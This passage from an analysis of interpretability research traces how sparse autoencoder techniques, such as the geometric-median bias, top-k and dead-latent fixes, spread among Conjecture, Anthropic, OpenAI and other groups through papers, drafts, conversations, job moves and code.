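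They also report a result that they say Google DeepMind had "independently described" in April. An SAE trained with a weak L1 penalty activates too many latents, but keeping only the top k or those above a fixed threshold can reduce the number after training. This sometimes works better than training an SAE with a stronger penalty to reach the same sparsity.

A shared detail can also be evidence that an idea spread, if two groups are unlikely to have chosen it separately. Any SAE with an L1 penalty needs some way to stop its decoder columns from growing, so two groups that both fix the column length at 1 may have done so independently. Initializing the bias to the geometric median is a less obvious choice, because the ordinary mean would also work, so two groups that both do this are less likely to have chosen it separately.

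### The main ideas and their lags

Counted from one publication to the next, the lags are:

| Idea | First source | Adopter | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs as a remedy for superposition | Conjecture, December 2022 | Cunningham's group, June 2023 | About 170 days | Open replication, with help from Sharkey |
| SAEs as a remedy for superposition | Conjecture, December 2022 | Anthropic, October 2023 | About 290 days | Credit in the paper, but Anthropic had parallel work |
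| Automated interpretability scores | OpenAI, May 2023 | Cunningham's group, July 2023 | 69 days | Reused code |
| Output bias at the geometric median | Anthropic, October 2023 | OpenAI, June 2024 | 246 days | Citation ("following") |
| Decoder columns of length 1 | Conjecture, December 2022 | OpenAI, June 2024 | About 540 days, or 246 from Anthropic's study | Citation ("following"), to Anthropic only |
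| Gradient adjustment for those columns | Anthropic, October 2023 | OpenAI, June 2024 | 246 days | Citation ("as described in") |
| Extra loss to revive dead latents | Anthropic, January 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | 4 to 5 months | Citation ("similar to") |
| Encoder rows that start parallel to decoder columns | Anthropic, April 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | None | Independent arrival ("concurrent") |
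| Top-k | Makhzani and Frey, 2013 | OpenAI, June 2024 | Over 10 years | Named suggestion, from Goh |
| Top-k for language models | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, June 2024 (test only) | Under a month | Direct comparison |
| Tied encoder and decoder weights | Older autoencoders; Cunningham's group, September 2023 | Not OpenAI | – | Rejected by name |
| Resampling of dead latents | Anthropic, October 2023 | OpenAI, for comparison SAEs only | – | Citation, matching settings |

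The 246 days run from 4 October 2023 to 6 June 2024. Lags from Conjecture's report are approximate, counted from the week of 12 December 2022.

Other labs used OpenAI's ideas before OpenAI adopted any of theirs. Cunningham's group used OpenAI's scoring method 69 days after its publication, and Anthropic did so after 148 days. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic follow OpenAI in converting activations to a whole-number scale before asking a language model to predict them. By May 2023, Anthropic had also adopted MMCS, a score for comparing dictionaries, from Conjecture. Anthropic's October 2023 study therefore combined the lab's own ideas with some from Conjecture and OpenAI.

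In the 69-day case, Cunningham's group had OpenAI's code, free use of its models and advice from its staff. The same group took more than twice as long to replicate Conjecture's method, and Conjecture's code was proprietary. Two cases are too few to show that access to code explains the difference in speed. The group may have started late on Conjecture's method, since it posted its replication only 33 days after Conjecture's April 2023 update. It also had personal help with that method from Sharkey, who became a co-author of the September paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues.

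### What OpenAI kept from Anthropic's recipe, and what it left out

OpenAI's top-k recipe is closer to Anthropic's October 2023 method than to its April 2024 method. It keeps the geometric median, the fixed column length and the gradient adjustment, which Anthropic had dropped by April. Gao and colleagues knew the April method, because they used parts of it for the ordinary SAEs they trained on GPT-4 for comparison. The most likely explanation is that they had settled the basics of their design before April.

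The fixed column length also suggests that the top-k SAE was adapted from an ordinary one. Ordinary SAEs already had this feature, and it helps a top-k SAE only a little, so someone designing one from scratch would have had little reason to try it.

For its ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, the OpenAI team resampled dead latents four times and tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps. Anthropic had also resampled four times, 25,000 steps apart, and had counted a latent as dead if it was inactive for 12,500 steps. These settings are so similar that the OpenAI team probably worked from Anthropic's appendix. For its top-k recipe, however, the team preferred the auxiliary loss and did not resample at all.

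Tied weights had lost support before OpenAI published its paper. They were common in older autoencoders with a single hidden layer, but by October 2023 Anthropic and Nanda had both found evidence against them. Gao and colleagues make the encoder and decoder match only at the start of training, and specify that, unlike Cunningham's group, they don't tie them.

A paper that says it follows another did not necessarily get the idea from it. Gao and colleagues say they follow Templeton and colleagues in counting a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Anthropic published that paper on 21 May 2024, 16 days before OpenAI's. OpenAI's auxiliary loss typically uses the same 10-million-token rule during training, and the team is very unlikely to have adopted the rule, trained its SAEs and written up the results in 16 days. It may have heard the number from Anthropic earlier,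 or it may have chosen the number itself and added the citation late. A late addition was possible, since the reference list gives an access date of 24 May, three days after Anthropic's paper, for Goh's 2016 article.

### Why publication dates overstate the lags

The lag between publications covers the time adopters take to hear of an idea, use it, and publish. If they saw a draft of the original paper, counting from its publication starts too late.

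The third part accounts for a good deal of OpenAI's 246 days. The Transformer Debugger, OpenAI's first public tool with SAEs, came out 160 days after Anthropic's October study, and OpenAI's earliest listed SAEs may date from 58 to 88 days after the study. These shorter figures apply to SAEs in general, since neither the tool nor the listing shows when OpenAI adopted a detail such as the geometric median.

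Differences in publishing habits can make one group look much slower than another. Joseph Bloom learned of ghost gradients about a week before he released SAEs trained with them, and he published on a forum where readers expected unfinished work. OpenAI's similar loss appeared four to five months after Anthropic's, as one part of a much larger paper, but OpenAI could have been using it by February.

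The dates can also understate a lag when adopters cite a source other than the first. OpenAI credits Anthropic for decoder columns of length 1, but Conjecture had used them ten months before Anthropic's study, so the lag for that idea is closer to 540 days than 246. When two groups developed an idea independently, the gap between their papers shows only who published first.

### Drafts and conversation

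Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI saw some of each other's interpretability work before publication. In 2022, people at OpenAI reproduced parts of *Toy Models of Superposition* from a draft, and the two groups later shared unpublished work on SAEs too.

Bricken and colleagues thank 15 people for detailed comments on the October 2023 study, listing them separately from colleagues at Anthropic. Four of them, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata, Dan Mossing and William Saunders, had worked on OpenAI's May 2023 automated interpretability paper and later contributed to OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in March 2024. So they were almost certainly at OpenAI when they commented on Anthropic's work.

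None of the four is among the nine people who wrote OpenAI's June 2024 paper, but Gao and colleagues thank three of them, Bills, Mossing and Saunders, for many discussions about autoencoders. Saunders also wrote an early tool for viewing an SAE's latents. So at least three people who discussed SAEs with OpenAI's team had seen Anthropic's work before it was public.

The same list includes Cunningham, Ewart, Huben and Riggs, four of the five people who wrote the independent group's paper. That paper came out in September, so they almost certainly did not need Anthropic's draft to learn the method. The list also includes Bruno Olshausen, who helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s, and Nanda, who published his replication alongside the study. Anthropic had discussed its preliminary results with several outside researchers and then invited them to comment publicly.

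In 2024 OpenAI shared an earlier version of its manuscript with Anthropic's Bricken, whom Gao and colleagues thank for feedback. They also thank 19 people for discussions, five of whom (Bricken, Cunningham, Tristan Hume, Chris Olah and Adly Templeton) co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. The list also includes Sharkey and Riggs; Glen Taggart, who published ProLU; and Nanda and Vikrant Varma, who worked on Google DeepMind's gated SAE. OpenAI's team was therefore in touch with people from most of the groups whose methods it compared with its own.

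Bricken's early reading may also help explain how quickly Anthropic tested top-k. OpenAI published on 6 June, and Anthropic's comparison, which required new training runs, appeared in its update for the same month. With advance notice, Anthropic could have started the runs before OpenAI published, although an experienced team might also have completed them in a few weeks.

Acknowledgements are limited evidence because they rarely include dates or details of what people discussed, and researchers sometimes thank people for small favours. Templeton had worked on resampling and ghost gradients at Anthropic and could have explained either one to the OpenAI team, but Anthropic had published both methods, so the team could equally have read about them. The 10-million-token rule, a minor detail, is the only part of OpenAI's recipe that may have reached the team before being published.

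People who have heard an author explain a method know which parts matter and what went wrong in earlier attempts, details that papers often omit. For example, Anthropic advised Nanda on mixing passages, which the October study mentions only in an appendix. The buffer Nanda built around that advice spread to Bloom and Marks.

### Job moves

A researcher who changes employer can bring a method along, but only if the new employer doesn't already have it. Most of the relevant moves came too late:

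| Person | Move | When | SAE work at the new employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | OpenAI to Anthropic | By 2021 | None, and no superposition paper yet |
| Trenton Bricken | Berkeley to Anthropic | January 2023 | Nothing published |
| Jonathan Marcus | To Anthropic | Between October 2023 and April 2024 | The one-layer study |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Independent group to Anthropic | Between October 2023 and May 2024 | The one-layer study |
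| Neel Nanda | To Google DeepMind | By April 2024 | Unclear |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Left OpenAI in May 2024 | SAEs with up to 34 million latents |
| Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI to Anthropic | Between June 2024 and January 2025 | SAEs with up to 34 million latents |

Olah had worked on interpretability with Goh at OpenAI before leaving to help found Anthropic. They worked together too early to have carried SAEs between the companies, but their connection gave later ideas a way to pass between them. It may explain why Goh received a draft of *Toy Models of Superposition* and why Olah was still talking to OpenAI's team in 2024.

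Anthropic listed Marcus and Cunningham as outside commenters in October 2023. By April 2024 Marcus had co-written the note on scaling laws for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, and by May both had co-written the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team already had a working method when they joined, so they could only improve it. Cunningham brought long experience with SAEs, which he used in Anthropic's June test of top-k.

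Anthropic's interpretability team hired 10 people in 2023 and had 17 in April 2024. By its own account, it provided a significant fraction of the jobs in the field. Outside researchers who did good work on SAEs were likely to join one of the few companies hiring, so their moves more often resulted from the method's spread than caused it.

The departures from OpenAI came later still. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team behind the June 2024 paper, left in the month before it appeared. Anything Leike might have told Anthropic about top-k became public a few weeks later, and Bricken had already seen the manuscript. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists Wu, who had managed OpenAI's core researchers on the project, at Anthropic, but by then OpenAI's paper and code were public.

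Whether Nanda brought SAEs to Google DeepMind is harder to judge. He had trained them by October 2023, at least 198 days before he published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* with the company's interpretability team on 19 April 2024. In that update, he and Conmy used SAEs on GPT-2 XL to take apart steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. They found a single latent for anger that worked better than the existing anger vector. Nanda could have brought the method to the team, but these publications don't show when he joined, and a colleague could also have learned it from the same public sources.

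If Nanda did bring the method to Google DeepMind, ideas moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind and back. Anthropic's researchers advised Nanda in 2023, Nanda helped Google DeepMind develop new activation rules in 2024, and Anthropic had adopted one of them by January 2025.

### Bricken and the path from Conjecture to Anthropic

Only Bricken's move to Anthropic clearly came early enough to matter for the method's first appearance at a company. *Trenton Bricken CV* lists him as a visiting researcher at a theoretical neuroscience centre in Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023, where he worked with Olshausen and others. He then joined Anthropic to work on superposition using sparse coding.

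While in Berkeley he had also commented on Conjecture's report, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thank him at the top of it. So the person who wrote Anthropic's first SAE had almost certainly seen Conjecture's results about a month before he started there. This and Anthropic's later use of MMCS are the best evidence that Conjecture influenced the company's choice of method.

But Bricken may not have needed the report to think of SAEs. He had already published research finding that denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove random noise from their inputs, develop sparse features. That work had influenced Conjecture, which tested the idea in an appendix to the report. On its toy data, denoising autoencoders also recovered the true features, but usually slightly less well than SAEs with an L1 penalty. They also worked only over a narrower range of settings, so Conjecture kept the L1 penalty.

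Anthropic's comment on the report described autoencoders that a team there was already training. If the comment dates from December 2022, somebody at Anthropic was using autoencoders before Bricken officially started. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that he was the first to implement sparse ones, unless the earlier autoencoders were of a different kind or he was already helping the team. Either way, several people were close to the idea at the end of 2022. Sharkey and his colleagues mention others they had talked to who were working on the same problem and had also doubted that such a simple method would recover the true features.

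In a later review, Sharkey guessed that his report had saved Anthropic and others working on superposition between 0.1 and 4 months. If he is right, Anthropic might soon have reached the method without it. He also thought that Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, which some people had criticised, was partly justified because two teams had built on the report in parallel.

Anthropic has described its role in different ways. Bricken and colleagues credit Conjecture for focusing on SAEs and call the investigation by Cunningham's group parallel to their own. *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic's information sheet for general readers, says the company's team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning to study the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic was not the first to do this, since Yun, Chen and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to BERT in 2021 and Conjecture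 had trained SAEs on a language model in 2022. The claim is more defensible if "pioneered" means that Anthropic developed the method further than anyone else and applied it to a commercial model.

Even people who followed the field could easily get the order of events wrong. One forum reader wrote a review that described the earlier papers as reproductions of Anthropic's results, then corrected it after Sharkey pointed out the dates. *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF* (2023), a student project at MIT, got the order right, crediting Sharkey's team with the proposal, then Cunningham's group, and then Anthropic, for further evidence.

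### Code

Outside researchers spread SAEs among themselves by sharing code, but the companies probably did not. Neither Conjecture nor Anthropic released its training code, so Cunningham's group and Nanda had to write their own from descriptions of the method.

Copying became much easier after Nanda, and then Bloom, published reusable code. Others also put released weights to use quickly. The rebuilt Neuronpedia opened with pages for Bloom's latents 52 days after he released his SAEs.

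Shared code also spreads errors, such as the drifting column lengths in Nanda's program. A shared error can help show where a program came from, because two people are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. No such error is known to link Anthropic's SAEs to OpenAI's.

Gao and colleagues report that Leo Gao wrote OpenAI's training program, including the parts that divide an SAE among many processors. Tom Dupré la Tour wrote OpenAI's versions of ProLU and the gated SAE himself, although Taggart had published an implementation of ProLU. OpenAI had good reasons to start afresh, since a program written for one graphics card could not have trained 16 million latents on GPT-4. OpenAI therefore learned from Anthropic through papers and conversation.

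In the other direction, OpenAI released code in 2023 and 2024. Cunningham's group ran OpenAI's 2023 program for explaining neurons, and Anthropic built its own version with Claude. The 2024 release included a training program that others could adapt, but top-k is so simple that many people didn't need it. EleutherAI, the Fudan group and Google DeepMind all trained top-k SAEs with their own programs.

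### Could common ancestry explain the resemblance?

The groups may resemble one another because they all learned from the same older work rather than from each other, and there is a good deal of support for this. Conjecture's report and OpenAI's paper both cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 work. Bricken and colleagues cite Subramanian and others, who had already used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable components in word embeddings. According to the MIT student project, neuroscientists had studied sparse autoencoders for decades under the name "expansion recoding".

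Bricken and Goh also had backgrounds in sparse coding, which gave them good reason to think of it when the problem of superposition came up. Bricken had worked with Olshausen, and his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity as something brains and AI systems share. Goh had applied a classical dictionary-learning algorithm to a neural network in 2016.

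Simple ideas also get reinvented often. Gao and colleagues point out that ProLU, published in April 2024, is essentially the same function as TRec, from 2014, and JumpReLU, from 2019. Its inventors had different aims each time, and the 2019 paper proposed it as a defence against inputs designed to fool a network. Wright and Sharkey described shrinkage in SAEs in 2024, but statisticians had known since Tibshirani's work in 1996 that an L1 penalty makes estimates too small. When two groups share an idea as simple as a threshold, that alone is weak evidence of contact between them.

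Shared sources therefore explain the general design well: more latents than dimensions, an L1 penalty, decoder columns of fixed norm, and an encoder initialized to match the decoder. They also explain how Conjecture and Anthropic could settle on such similar autoencoders with little contact.

The older literature explains the method better than the timing. Sparse coding was 26 years old when *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022, and a paper applying it to BERT had been public for 18 months. Conjecture published its work on SAEs three months later, citing Anthropic's superposition results as its motivation. Within a year and a half of *Toy Models*, Cunningham's group, Anthropic, OpenAI and several outside researchers had all trained SAEs on language models. Most of this work started from Anthropic's statement of the problem, even where the solution came from older literature.

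The older literature also does not account for the smaller details in OpenAI's recipe. Sparse coding does not require the bias to start at the geometric median, or dead latents to be resampled exactly four times. The gradient adjustment solves a problem that arises only when fixed-length columns are trained with one family of algorithms. Gao and colleagues cite Anthropic for the median and the gradient adjustment, which are the clearest cases of transfer between the two companies.

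Top-k allows a more direct test, because both companies knew about it. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues cited Makhzani and Frey's ten-year-old paper on the idea in a passage about making a network's own units easier to interpret, but they kept the L1 penalty in their SAE. Four months later, Anthropic was still trying to fix that penalty with a tanh function. At OpenAI, Goh suggested top-k, and the team built its method around it. Anthropic reported testing top-k SAEs only after OpenAI had shown that they worked.
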